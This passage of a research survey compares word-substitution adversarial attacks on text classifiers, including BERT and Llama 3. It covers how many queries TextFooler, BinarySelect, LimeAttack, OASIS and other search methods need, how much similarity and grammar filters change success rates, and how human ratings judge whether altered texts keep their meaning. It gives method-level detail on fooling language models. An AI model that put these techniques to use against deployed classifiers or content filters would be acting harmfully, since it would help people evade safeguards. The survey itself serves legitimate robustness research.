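The genetic search found a few more successful attacks and changed slightly fewer words, but it made 42 times as many queries. The gap was also small under much stricter filters (10.6% against 12.0%).

With equal filters, the genetic search is stronger than TextFooler's, although the original TextFooler article reported that TextFooler had a higher success rate and replaced fewer words than the genetic attack. Morris and colleagues conclude that this reported advantage came from looser filters. TextFooler's ranking still takes little computation and loses surprisingly little performance.

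Yoo and colleagues found that beam search made better use of extra queries than a genetic search did. Beam search works like full greedy search but keeps several of the best altered texts after each round, so one bad choice doesn't ruin the attack. With eight texts kept per round, it succeeded on 81.2% of MR sentences with HowNet candidates, using 632 queries. The genetic search reached 80.0% with 1,670 queries, and it beat this beam search in only one of the 15 comparisons.

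The highest success rates usually came from particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of altered texts towards the best ones found so far. It reached 82.4% on the same MR sentences, so at least that share of them had a successful attack within the permitted candidates, and deletion ranking missed more than a third of those. With counter-fitted embeddings and the same strict filters, particle swarm optimisation reached only 21.8% and random order 17.6%. No order could have achieved a high success rate there, because few successful attacks existed.

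### Finding the important words with fewer queries

Scoring every word is slow when the text is long and the victim is a large model. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, reduce the number of queries by searching for the most important word instead of scoring them all. Their method splits the text in half, deletes each half in turn, and continues with the half whose deletion lowers the correct label's probability more. It repeats this until one word remains. A text of n words needs about log₂(n) splits, with two queries for each, so the first word costs

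2 log₂(n)

queries. For 256 words that is 16 queries instead of 256.

BinarySelect stores every probability it has measured in a tree. To find the next word, it goes back to the unexplored segment with the largest drop and splits that one. The toy review "great film, clever script" shows the steps:

1. Deleting "great film" lowers the probability of the positive label by 0.275, and deleting "clever script" lowers it by 0.111. The search continues with "great film".
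2. Deleting "great" lowers the probability by 0.253, and deleting "film" by 0.006. "Great" is the first word, after four queries.
3. The largest unexplored drop belongs to "clever script". Splitting it takes two more queries and gives "clever" as the second word.

Ordinary deletion scoring needs four queries to rank all four words, so BinarySelect uses more queries on a text this short. In the worst case, when the attack needs the score of every word, BinarySelect uses almost twice as many queries as deletion scoring. It saves queries when the text is long and the attack needs the scores of only a few words.

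Ghosh and Rusert measured the reduction in queries on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets, using ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. Finding ten words in an IMDB review took an average of 57 queries, compared with 231 for scoring every word. On AG News, it took only slightly fewer, 36 instead of 40.

The shortcut makes the order less accurate. Suppose one half of a text contains words with weights of 2.0 and −1.5, and the other half contains two words with weights of 0.6 each. The halves add up to 0.5 and 1.2, so BinarySelect searches the second half first and does not find the strongest word in the text. In 583 of the 1,000 IMDB reviews, the word with the highest deletion score was missing from BinarySelect's top ten. It was missing from ten randomly chosen words in 921 reviews, so BinarySelect is far better than chance but does not closely match the full ranking.

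In complete attacks with WordNet synonyms, Ghosh and Rusert report that BinarySelect used 32% fewer queries on Yelp, with a loss of about five points in effectiveness. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) compared BinarySelect with deletion ranking on newer models, including Llama 3, without limiting the number of replaced words. BinarySelect used more queries than deletion ranking on all six models they tested on IMDB. A less accurate order leads to more swaps, and each extra swap requires queries to test its candidates. Ghosh and Rusert allow a limit on the number of replaced words, which caps these extra queries and may explain part of the disagreement.

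Belde and colleagues propose several ways to combine the two approaches:

- **Hybrid Select** divides the text into N parts and follows the most important one. Once a part is short enough, usually 10% of the text, it scores the remaining words individually.
- **Sentence-level Hybrid Select** starts by dividing the text into sentences, so that it doesn't cut through the middle of one.
- **Dynamic Select** chooses N according to the length of the text, using the values that needed the fewest queries on a separate set of examples.

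The table shows the average number of queries per successful attack on IMDB. The sentence-level version uses N = 3 for any further divisions.

| Victim | Deletion ranking | BinarySelect | Sentence-level Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 425 | 484 | 362 |
| DeBERTa | 303 | 372 | 302 |
| GPT-2 | 593 | 652 | 443 |
| GPT-Neo | 462 | 583 | 445 |
| T5 | 412 | 480 | 368 |
| Llama 3 | 430 | 547 | 454 |

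The article reports savings of up to 25.82% and gives the example of a fall from 484 to 362 queries on DistilBERT, where 484 is the query count for BinarySelect. Compared with plain deletion ranking, the saving is about 15% on DistilBERT and averages about 8% over the six models. On Llama 3, the sentence-level version needs more queries than deletion ranking.

Success rates stayed about the same or rose, but the new method replaced more words on five of the six models. On Llama 3, for example, the share of words replaced rose from 7% to 10%. Belde and colleagues found a larger tradeoff of the same kind when they compared their methods with PWWS and another established attack. Their methods needed at most a quarter of the queries but replaced two to four times as large a share of the words.

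Scoring words by importance accounts for only about 19% of TextFooler's queries on IMDB reviews, so a faster ranking can't save many queries. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps TextFooler's ranking and reduces the queries used to test replacements. It records how much each replacement lowered the correct label's probability in earlier texts. When the same word appears again, it tests only the candidates whose past effect was significantly larger than that of a chosen reference candidate. This saved 32.6% of queries on average.

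An attacker can rank words without any queries by training a separate model to predict which words matter, as an earlier method called E2A does. Lv and colleagues point out that E2A's performance may depend on how closely the attacker's training texts resemble the victim's, and that the extra training takes considerable effort.

### Ordering words when only the label is visible

Deletion scores don't help much when the victim model returns only a label. In the toy review, the prediction stays positive no matter which single word the attacker deletes, so all four words get the same score.

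Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, recover an order by hiding several words at once. They adapted LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions. The attack makes altered copies of the text in which a mask token replaces random words, and asks the victim to label each copy. It then fits a linear model to the labels:

g = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is still visible and 0 if the mask hides it. The weight θᵢ serves as the importance score of word i. A word gets a high weight if copies that contain it tend to keep the original label.

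The toy review has four words, which gives 16 ways to hide some, all or none of them. The prediction becomes negative only in the four copies with both "great" and "clever" hidden. Fitting the linear model to all 16 labels gives "great" and "clever" a weight of 0.5 each and the other two words a weight of 0. These weights identify the two words that matter, but not that "great" matters more.

Real attacks have much less information to work with. Zhu and colleagues use one masked copy per word, so ranking takes about as many queries as deletion scoring. For a 20-word sentence, the method must estimate 21 weights from 20 labels. Many sets of weights fit those labels equally well, and the method chooses among them by penalising nonzero weights. If no copy changes the label, the labels provide no basis for ranking the words.

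In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the linear model had no significant advantage when probabilities were available. Deletion scores already capture each word's influence well enough in that case.

LimeAttack can't tell which unsuccessful swaps came closest to changing the label, so it keeps about ten altered texts at each step. A third of them are the most similar to the original, a third are the least similar, and the rest are chosen at random. The very similar texts preserve the meaning, while the others give the attack a better chance of reaching a different label.

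Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, describe two later attacks that estimate word importance in other ways. VIWHard trains its own model to recognise important words, so the ranking requires no queries to the victim model. TextHacker keeps a table of importance scores and updates it during the attack, based on which changes flip the label.

OASIS orders whole attacks, not words. It tries one attack after another on the same text until one succeeds or the shared budget of 1,000 queries runs out. Chen and colleagues chose the sequence by testing combinations of three out of seven attacks on 100 MR sentences. HQAAttack goes first, starting from an altered text that already fools the victim and then reducing the changes. If it fails, VIWHard and TextHacker follow.

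The table shows success rates on SST-2, the set of short film reviews. An attack could change at most 10% of the words, and the altered review had to stay very similar to the original. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, a large language model, both with and without training on labelled reviews.

| Victim | LimeAttack | VIWHard | TextHacker | HQAAttack | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 31.6% | 25.8% | 15.1% | 43.8% | 44.8% |
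| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 22.9% | 17.7% | 18.7% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5, not fine-tuned | 47.2% | 45.4% | 17.1% | 18.5% | 48.7% |

LimeAttack and VIWHard, which estimate word importance before replacing anything, did far better than HQAAttack on the untrained Qwen2.5 but worse on the two trained classifiers. The three attacks also choose and refine replacements differently, so the reversal may have causes other than word order. No comparison in the article varies only the order, as the random-order tests did for attacks that have access to probabilities.

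## Does the choice of allowed words matter? Experiments on candidates and filters

When strict filters left few permitted replacements, no search method changed the classifier's prediction on more than about a fifth of MR sentences. This suggests that the supply of replacements matters more than the search method. Several experiments on BERT keep the greedy search and change only the words it may substitute or the filters those words must pass.

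### TextFooler without its sentence filter

In an early test of this kind, Jin and colleagues switched off TextFooler's sentence filter, which uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), and attacked BERT again.

| Dataset | Accuracy after, with filter | Accuracy after, without | Words replaced, with | Words replaced, without | Queries, with | Queries, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 6.2% | 16.7% | 14.8% | 166 | 131 |
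| IMDB | 13.6% | 11.2% | 6.1% | 4.0% | 1,134 | 884 |
| SNLI | 4.0% | 3.6% | 18.5% | 18.3% | 60 | 57 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 9.6% | 7.9% | 15.2% | 14.5% | 78 | 70 |

The filter stopped very few attacks. Removing it raised the success rate from 86.6% to 92.8% on MR and from 95.5% to 96.0% on SNLI. When the filter removes the worst candidates, an attack can often succeed with the next ones on the list. The filter had more effect on which words the attack used. Without it, "melrose place" became "melrose mise" instead of "melrose spot", and a film's "very expressive" animated faces became "very diction" instead of "very affective".

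The average USE similarity between the original and altered MR sentences was 0.65 with the filter and 0.58 without it. Even 0.65 is far below the 0.878 minimum set in TextFooler's code, probably because that minimum applies to each swap separately, so the changes can add up.

### Comparing with the original text

Hauser and colleagues measured how much this loophole matters. They changed TextFooler's sentence filter to always compare the altered text with the original, and tried higher thresholds. The table shows success rates against BERT, with both similarities expressed as cosines.

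| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Text to compare with | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Text before the swap | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The second and third rows have the same thresholds and differ only in the text used for comparison. Changing that text lowered the attack's success rate by 60 points on AG News and 41 on Yelp. A filter that compares each candidate with the original text limits the total change, so every swap leaves less room for later ones. The drop was probably larger on AG News because attacks there usually need more swaps than attacks on short Yelp reviews.

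An attack that made its comparisons with the original text, as Jin and colleagues' article describes, would have succeeded much less often in these tests.

### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues tightened the filters further. Their attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's search and makes three changes:

- The cosine similarity between a word and its replacement must be at least 0.9, up from 0.5. This reduces the largest permitted angle between the two word vectors from 60 degrees to about 26.
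- The cosine similarity between sentence vectors must be at least 0.98. A version of BERT trained to judge sentence similarity produces the vectors in place of USE, so this number isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.878.
- A replacement must not introduce an error that LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, can detect.

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set the two thresholds. They first chose a word threshold of 0.9 from ratings of word pairs. Keeping that fixed, they generated altered texts at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved.

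| Dataset | TextFooler: success | TFAdjusted: success | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 71.1 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 87.9 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 76.0 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 87.3 |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 80.3 |

Assuming the starting accuracies reported in the TextFooler article, BERT would still classify about 77% of MR sentences and 92% of Yelp reviews correctly after TFAdjusted, compared with 11.5% and 6.6% after TextFooler.

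The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the TextFooler figures for the three review datasets match Jin and colleagues' published results, which came from other copies of BERT. For MR, however, Morris and colleagues also tested TextFooler's looser filters themselves when they compared ranking with genetic search. Switching to TFAdjusted's stricter filters cut the success rate by at least 80 points with either search, while switching searches changed it by less than four points with either set of filters. Under the stricter filters, the genetic search used about 4,400 queries per attack, compared with 27 for the ranking attack, and its success rate was 1.4 points higher. Scoring the words in an average MR sentence takes about 20 queries, so the ranking attack can have tested only a handful of replacements.

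Morris and colleagues also published ten randomly chosen attack attempts on MR. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. The stricter filters blocked an attack that changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and another that changed a "powerful" story to a "pompous" one. Both swaps damage the meaning, so the blocked attacks provide little evidence about BERT.

Only one attempt succeeded under both sets of filters, on a lukewarm review that praised a film's "clever bits". TFAdjusted replaced "bits" with "traits", while TextFooler replaced it with "smithereens". "Traits" was close enough to "bits" to pass the 0.9 threshold, so it should have been among TextFooler's candidates too. When several candidates flip the label, TextFooler chooses the one with the highest USE similarity, so either "smithereens" scored higher than "traits" or "traits" failed the USE filter. Either would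 be evidence against USE as a test of meaning. BERT was only 60.8% confident in its original prediction, so this review was easier to flip than most of the others.

### Removing one filter at a time

Morris and colleagues removed each of the three filters in turn, leaving the other two in place, to find out which mattered most. The table shows success rates against BERT.

| Filters | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
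|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| No grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| No sentence filter | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| No word filter | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

Removing the word filter raises the attack's success rate the most. With only the other two filters in place, the attack succeeds on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the published result for TextFooler. Removing the sentence filter has a smaller effect but still at least doubles the success rate on every dataset.

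Removing the grammar checker adds less than two points. The other two filters may already have removed most of the replacements it would have caught, so it could still reject many if used alone.

The sentence filter looks weaker here than in Hauser and colleagues' tests, where changing the comparison text alone stopped most attacks on AG News. TFAdjusted applies its filters at each step of the search, as TextFooler does. If its sentence filter also compares each text with the previous one, small changes can accumulate, and the experiment underestimates how effective a sentence filter can be.

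### What the filters let through

A stricter filter gives better replacements only if better replacements score higher on it. Chiang and Lee tested this on AG News texts that TextFooler had attacked. For each replaced word, they collected synonyms for the sense used in the text and several kinds of unsuitable replacement. They then measured how well a threshold on word similarity separates the two groups, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing.

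| Unsuitable replacement | Separation from correct synonyms |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms for another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

Word similarity is good at excluding antonyms and unrelated words but poor at excluding synonyms for the wrong sense. It scores below 0.5 on other forms of the same word, because forms such as "recommends" tend to be closer to "recommend" than its real synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore removes many real synonyms before it removes these forms, which often make a sentence ungrammatical.

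Sentence similarity can also stay high when a swap changes the meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in each text and compared USE vectors for the 15-word window around a swap. Even when the replacements were random common words, the average cosine similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more. Antonyms lowered similarity about as much as synonyms did. Other sentence encoders behaved similarly, so switching encoders may not solve the problem.

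The grammar checker, LanguageTool, missed most of the incorrect verb forms in a test by Chiang and Lee. They took 1,039 AG News texts in which it found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs in each to an incorrect form. LanguageTool then found an average of only 0.97 errors per text. This helps explain why TFAdjusted often succeeds by changing the form of a word. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, TFAdjusted changed "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films", and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive.

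### Where the candidates come from

The same filter can affect different candidate sets very differently. When Hauser and colleagues added a minimum word similarity of 0.5 to PWWS, its success rate against BERT fell from 65.0% to 16.4% on AG News and from 92.2% to 33.3% on Yelp. TextFooler has the same limit and still succeeded on 85.0% and 90.5%, respectively. Its candidates come from the same word vectors that the filter uses, so many pass. Most of PWWS's successes evidently relied on WordNet synonyms that aren't close to the original word in those vectors. Some of these may still be good synonyms, because words that a dictionary lists as synonyms can have dissimilar vectors.

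Yoo and colleagues found equally large differences when they ran deletion ranking with candidates from three sources: word embeddings, WordNet and HowNet. They set every similarity threshold to 0.9, but applied the word filter only to candidates from the embeddings, because they assumed that words from WordNet and HowNet were already similar enough and couldn't be sure that the embeddings contained all of those words.

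| BERT trained on | Embeddings, with word filter | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 17.0% | 54.0% | 53.6% |
| SNLI | 18.5% | 46.7% | 84.8% |
| Yelp | 33.7% | 54.3% | 91.9% |

The WordNet attacks also used a different sentence filter (USE) from the other two (BERTScore), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the candidate source. It still shows that a sentence threshold of 0.9 isn't necessarily strict, since attacks with HowNet candidates met it and changed the classifier's prediction on most Yelp reviews.

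The number of candidates matters too. *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) kept the search fixed and raised the number of candidates per word from 10 to 50 in attacks on BERT with AG News. The success rate rose by 19% and the number of queries by 121%. The attack also replaced 15% fewer words, and the altered texts had slightly higher USE similarity to the originals. With more candidates, an attack is more likely to find a single replacement that greatly lowers the classifier's score for the correct label.

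The effect depended on the source of the candidate words. Attacks that used WordNet or HowNet hardly changed, probably because those databases list few substitutes for most words. Zhan and colleagues argue that the set of allowed words affects an attack much more than the search method does. Morris and colleagues' results on MR strongly support this, at least for attacks with no limit on how many words they can replace.

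### Replacing the search with random choices

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) first tried a more elaborate search, DiscreteZOO, which they adapted from image attacks that estimate gradients from a model's outputs. DiscreteZOO tests some of a word's neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings and records how each affects the prediction. It combines these results into a direction in the embedding space and tries the word nearest to where that direction leads. This gave little or no improvement over existing searches, so they compared it with much cruder methods.

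The simplest method goes through the words of a text once, in random order, and tries one randomly chosen candidate for each. It keeps each replacement unless the replacement worsens the attack's score, and it stops if the classifier's predicted label changes. Two variants try the farthest or the closest permitted neighbour instead of a random one. A third variant makes repeated passes through the text, so it can replace the same word more than once.

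Berger and colleagues ran these methods against BERT with three levels of filtering. The strict level required a word similarity of at least 0.9, a BERTScore of at least 0.9 and the same part of speech. The middle level lowered both thresholds to 0.7. The loosest level had no filters, and the attack could use any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours. The table shows success rates.

| Method | MR, strict | MR, middle | MR, none | SNLI, strict | SNLI, middle | SNLI, none |
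|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy search | 20.6% | 84.6% | 100.0% | 19.9% | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| Deletion ranking | 17.0% | 78.8% | 99.8% | 18.7% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Random order, best candidate | 16.8% | 76.7% | 99.6% | 18.3% | 87.3% | 100.0% |
| Random candidate, repeated passes | 17.3% | 63.9% | 98.7% | 18.7% | 84.5% | 99.9% |
| Farthest candidate, one pass | 12.3% | 36.1% | 78.3% | 11.6% | 57.2% | 81.0% |
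| Random candidate, one pass | 11.5% | 33.6% | 68.3% | 10.1% | 47.3% | 70.0% |
| Closest candidate, one pass | 11.1% | 27.0% | 55.5% | 7.9% | 32.0% | 58.0% |

Without filters, almost any method that tests enough candidates succeeds. Attacking words in random order worked as well as ranking them first for flipping the label. Deletion ranking did need fewer queries on MR (148 versus 173), because it avoided testing up to 50 candidates for each of many unimportant words.

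Trying one random candidate per word flipped BERT's prediction on 68.3% of MR sentences, with an average of only 12 queries. But this attack changed 50.6% of the words, or about ten in an average sentence. Replacing half of a sentence with loosely related words can easily change its meaning, so this result is poor evidence that BERT makes mistakes. Full greedy search changed only 9.2% of the words, or about two per sentence, but it could choose the most damaging of 50 unfiltered neighbours for each word.

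Under the strict filters, all the methods had success rates between 7.9% and 22.0%. Particle swarm optimisation had the highest rate, on MR, but needed about 2,500 queries, while full greedy search reached 20.6% with 35.

### How few neighbours remain

The strict filters leave little to search. Berger and colleagues counted neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, which contain 65,713 words. At a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9, the average word has 0.72 neighbours. Among words with at least one neighbour, the average is 2.63, so only about 27% of the words have any:

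0.72 / 2.63 = 0.27

The part-of-speech and BERTScore filters remove some of those. The figures count every word in the vocabulary equally, so the words in a typical review may have more or fewer neighbours.

In a 20-word sentence that matched these averages, five or six words would have replacements, giving roughly a thousand altered versions, which is few enough to remove most of the search difficulty that ranking attacks were designed to overcome.

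The attack results show how small the search space is. Full greedy search needed an average of 7.2 queries on SNLI, so a typical sentence pair had at most about six permitted swaps. DiscreteZOO samples candidates at random, but under the strict filters its success rate on MR was the same in all three runs, probably because it tested nearly every permitted replacement each time.

### Loose filters and brittle predictions

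Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is relatively robust to these attacks when the replacements preserve meaning and grammar, which would mean that TextFooler's headline results came mainly from loose filters. Berger and colleagues reply, in effect, that the strict filters make the test too narrow. They also consider the victim models very brittle, because choosing one of about three close neighbours is "already enough to flip the label in many cases".

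The results clearly support the first claim about where TextFooler's success came from. On MR, the same search's success rate fell from 91.1% to 10.6% when only the filters changed. Berger and colleagues' own results also support the claim, because choosing the farthest permitted neighbour always flipped more labels than choosing the closest. The gap on MR was almost 23 points without filters and about one point with strict filters, presumably because the farthest and closest neighbours were then often the same word.

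It is harder to conclude from the low success rates that BERT is robust, because an attack also fails when a text has no permitted replacements. That text counts in BERT's favour even though the attack never tested the prediction. The same applies when a review depends on "great" and the filters allow no substitute for it. A similarity threshold of 0.9 also excludes some good replacements. Hauser and colleagues criticise Morris and colleagues' thresholds for this reason, after finding that human raters accepted some less similar word pairs.

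The claim of brittleness in "many cases" also needs qualifying. Under the strict filters, a single random pass succeeds on about one text in nine or ten, and the best searches succeed on about one in five. Several very different searches reached nearly the same maximum and there was little left to find, so about four-fifths of the texts probably contain no successful attack within these limits.

Even so, a flip rate of one in five is high when an attacker has so few words to choose from. Some of the flips are clearly BERT's mistakes, because a review that advises readers to skip "the films" is no more favourable than one that advises them to skip "the film". On SNLI the evidence of mistakes is weaker, since some flips may be reasonable responses to a changed hypothesis.

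Most of the disagreement concerns words of intermediate similarity. When Berger and colleagues lowered both thresholds from 0.9 to 0.7, the success rate of deletion ranking rose from 17.0% to 78.8% on MR and from 18.7% to 88.4% on SNLI. Jin and colleagues gave the same word threshold of 0.7 in their article. If most of the extra replacements preserve the meaning, BERT has a serious weakness that the strict tests miss. Otherwise, the attacks succeed mainly by changing what the text says. The similarity scores can't show which is true, because they don't reliably separate correct synonyms from unsuitable words.

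## Do the altered texts keep their meaning? Human ratings and dictionary checks

Similarity scores can't show whether an attack preserves meaning, so several groups have asked people. The answers range from "mostly" to "almost never", partly because the groups asked different questions. Some had readers label the altered text and checked whether the original label was still correct. Others showed readers both versions and asked whether the meaning was the same. A text can easily keep its label even though its meaning has changed. For example, a film review is still negative if an attack turns a complaint about the plot into a complaint about the actors.

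### What the original articles reported

Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers judge 100 altered MR sentences and 100 altered SNLI pairs. The SNLI pairs had fooled BERT. The MR sentences came from attacks on the LSTM, and those attacks needed slightly fewer word swaps than attacks on BERT.

| Test | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Altered text got the same label as the original | 92% | 85% |
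| Similarity of meaning, from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Grammar of originals, from 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of altered texts, from 1 to 5 | 4.01 | 4.27 |

For the similarity score, the judges rated each pair similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). Out of 100 pairs, an average of 0.91 could mean 91 similar and 9 dissimilar, or 82 similar and 18 ambiguous. "Similar" is also a lenient standard, since two sentences can be similar and still say different things.

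Jin and colleagues' error analysis lists three kinds of failure: synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, grammatical errors, and changes of content that matter for the task. Their example of the third is the swap of "kid" for "girl". They note that such a change may not affect the sentiment of a review but can fundamentally change an entailment. The lower label agreement on SNLI is consistent with this.

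In one of Jin and colleagues' example pairs, the original and the TextFooler output seem to be swapped. The text labeled as the original contains "cuts to the knot" and "face your scares", while the text labeled as the output contains "cuts to the core" and "face your fears". The supposed output reads like an ordinary review, and the supposed original reads as if a program had replaced some of its words with synonyms. Jin and colleagues nevertheless cite a phrase from the more natural version as evidence that TextFooler produces smooth text.

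Ren and colleagues hired six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to help evaluate PWWS. The workers labelled a mix of original and altered texts and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a machine had modified each one.

| Texts | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, altered | Machine rating, original | Machine rating, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-level CNN | 98.0% | 93.0% | 1.80 | 2.50 |
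| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 93.0% | 88.0% | 1.70 | 2.08 |
| AG News, character-level CNN | 63.9% | 58.0% | 2.62 | 2.89 |

The workers' accuracy fell by only five or six points, and Ren and colleagues conclude that people can hardly perceive the changes. But they never asked the workers whether the meaning was the same. The altered texts also included failed attacks. On AG News, PWWS had changed the prediction on only about 12 of the 100 stories, so the AG News results are weak evidence about successful attacks.

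### Asking whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks from each dataset and showed ten Mechanical Turk workers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4, or "agree", as the minimum for an acceptable attack.

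| Dataset | Meaning, TextFooler | Meaning, TFAdjusted | TextFooler outputs with added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 52.8% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 61.2% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 28.3% |

TextFooler's average rating was 3.28, slightly above "not sure", and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. Tightening the filters raised the ratings to about 4, though the Yelp rating stayed just below the proposed minimum, and reduced the success rate to under 15%.

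The averages combine attacks that changed a text's meaning with attacks that barely did. In one attack on BERT, a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A reader would no longer take that for praise, so BERT's switch to negative was reasonable. In another, "a passable date film" became "a presentable date film", and BERT went from 99.1% negative to 86.6% positive, although the swap hardly changes the reviewer's opinion. The workers also disagreed with each other, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

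Half of TextFooler's outputs had more errors than their originals when checked with LanguageTool, a grammar checker. The rate was lower on the entailment datasets, at 26.7% on SNLI and 20.1% on MultiNLI. Long reviews need more swaps, so there are more chances to introduce an error.

People rarely make many of these errors. In 3,115 outputs from TextFooler and the genetic attack, cases of "a" before a plural word rose from 20 to 294. Phrases like "can't compares", with the wrong verb form after an auxiliary, rose from 25 to 328. TFAdjusted has an error rate of zero on this test because LanguageTool is one of its filters, but its true rate is higher because LanguageTool misses most incorrect verb forms.

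Morris and colleagues also mixed original MR sentences with sentences altered by TextFooler and asked workers which ones a computer had altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged 57% of the altered sentences and 18.6% of the originals. With TFAdjusted, overall accuracy fell to 58.8%.

### Rating one swap at a time

A reader who compares two long passages may overlook a bad word swap, so Hauser and colleagues had people judge single swaps from attacks on BERT. For each attack, they collected ratings of 100 word pairs shown alone and 100 swaps shown in an 11-word fragment of the text. People rated whether the meaning was preserved on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 5 meant "somewhat agree".

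| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5, words alone | Rated above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 21% | 13% |

The two attacks scored about the same when workers saw only the words. In context, the average for PWWS fell by more than a point. Hauser and colleagues attribute the drop to WordNet synonyms for the wrong sense of a word.

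They then estimated how many whole attacks are valid, meaning that every swap in the text would score above 5. Let q be the share of valid swaps and p(i) the share of successful attacks that make exactly i swaps. If the swaps in a text are independent, then

P(valid attack) ≈ p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + …

TextFooler's q is 0.24, so an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% with two swaps, 1.4% with three, and 0.08% with five. Hauser and colleagues conclude that around 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, and a slightly smaller share of PWWS's. PWWS has a lower q but a similar estimate, so more of its attacks must have needed only one or two swaps.

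The 4% is easy to check roughly, because only 11% of TextFooler's outputs on AG News and 26% on Yelp changed just one or two words. Counting the datasets equally gives 18.5%. If all of those changed just one word and all the others changed three, the formula gives its highest possible value:

0.185 × 0.24 + 0.815 × 0.24³ = 0.056

If all of the 18.5% changed two words and the rest changed many, the result is 0.185 × 0.24² = 0.011. The answer must therefore be between about 1% and 6%, and most of a 4% estimate must come from attacks that changed one word.

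### Is the 4% estimate too low?

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps in a text are not really independent. Some texts may contain many words with good substitutes and others hardly any. Suppose the chance of a valid swap is 40% in half of the texts and 8% in the other half, which still averages 24%. An attack with three swaps is then valid 3.2% of the time, more than twice the 1.4% expected if swaps were independent. At the extreme, if each text's swaps were either all valid or all invalid, about 24% of attacks would be valid.

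Hauser and colleagues give two reasons why their estimate may instead be too high. One is that readers are probably less willing to accept a text with several changes, even if each change is acceptable by itself. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The other reason is that the last swap tends to be milder than the others, because TextFooler chooses it by similarity. If the chances for three swaps are 16%, 16% and 40%, the average is still 24%, but the chance that all three are valid is only 1.0%. In an attack with a single swap, however, that swap is also the last one, so its chance of being valid would be 40%, not 24%. Since these attacks account for most of the 4%, the milder last swap could well make the estimate too low.

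The sample is also small. With 24 valid swaps out of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 33%. None of these corrections would make most of TextFooler's outputs valid by this standard, but the standard is strict, because a single swap that raters consider neutral disqualifies a whole review.

The estimate also covers only the attacks that TextFooler found. Milder replacements might have led to a wrong prediction in some texts, so valid attacks could exist for more than 4% of texts.

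### Checking the swaps against a dictionary

Chiang and Lee replaced the human raters with WordNet. They took 4,140 AG News texts on which PWWS had fooled BERT, used a program to determine the sense of each original word, and looked up whether the replacement was a synonym for that sense. Of the 26,600 swaps:

- 5,398 (about 20%) used a synonym for the right sense.
- 20,055 (75.4%) used a synonym for a different sense.
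- About 3.8% used another form of the same word, such as a different tense.

In one story about a poisoned politician, a scientist had "analyzed his blood". The attack changed this to "analyzed his lineage", which doesn't fit the story because "lineage" is a synonym for "blood" only in the sense of ancestry.

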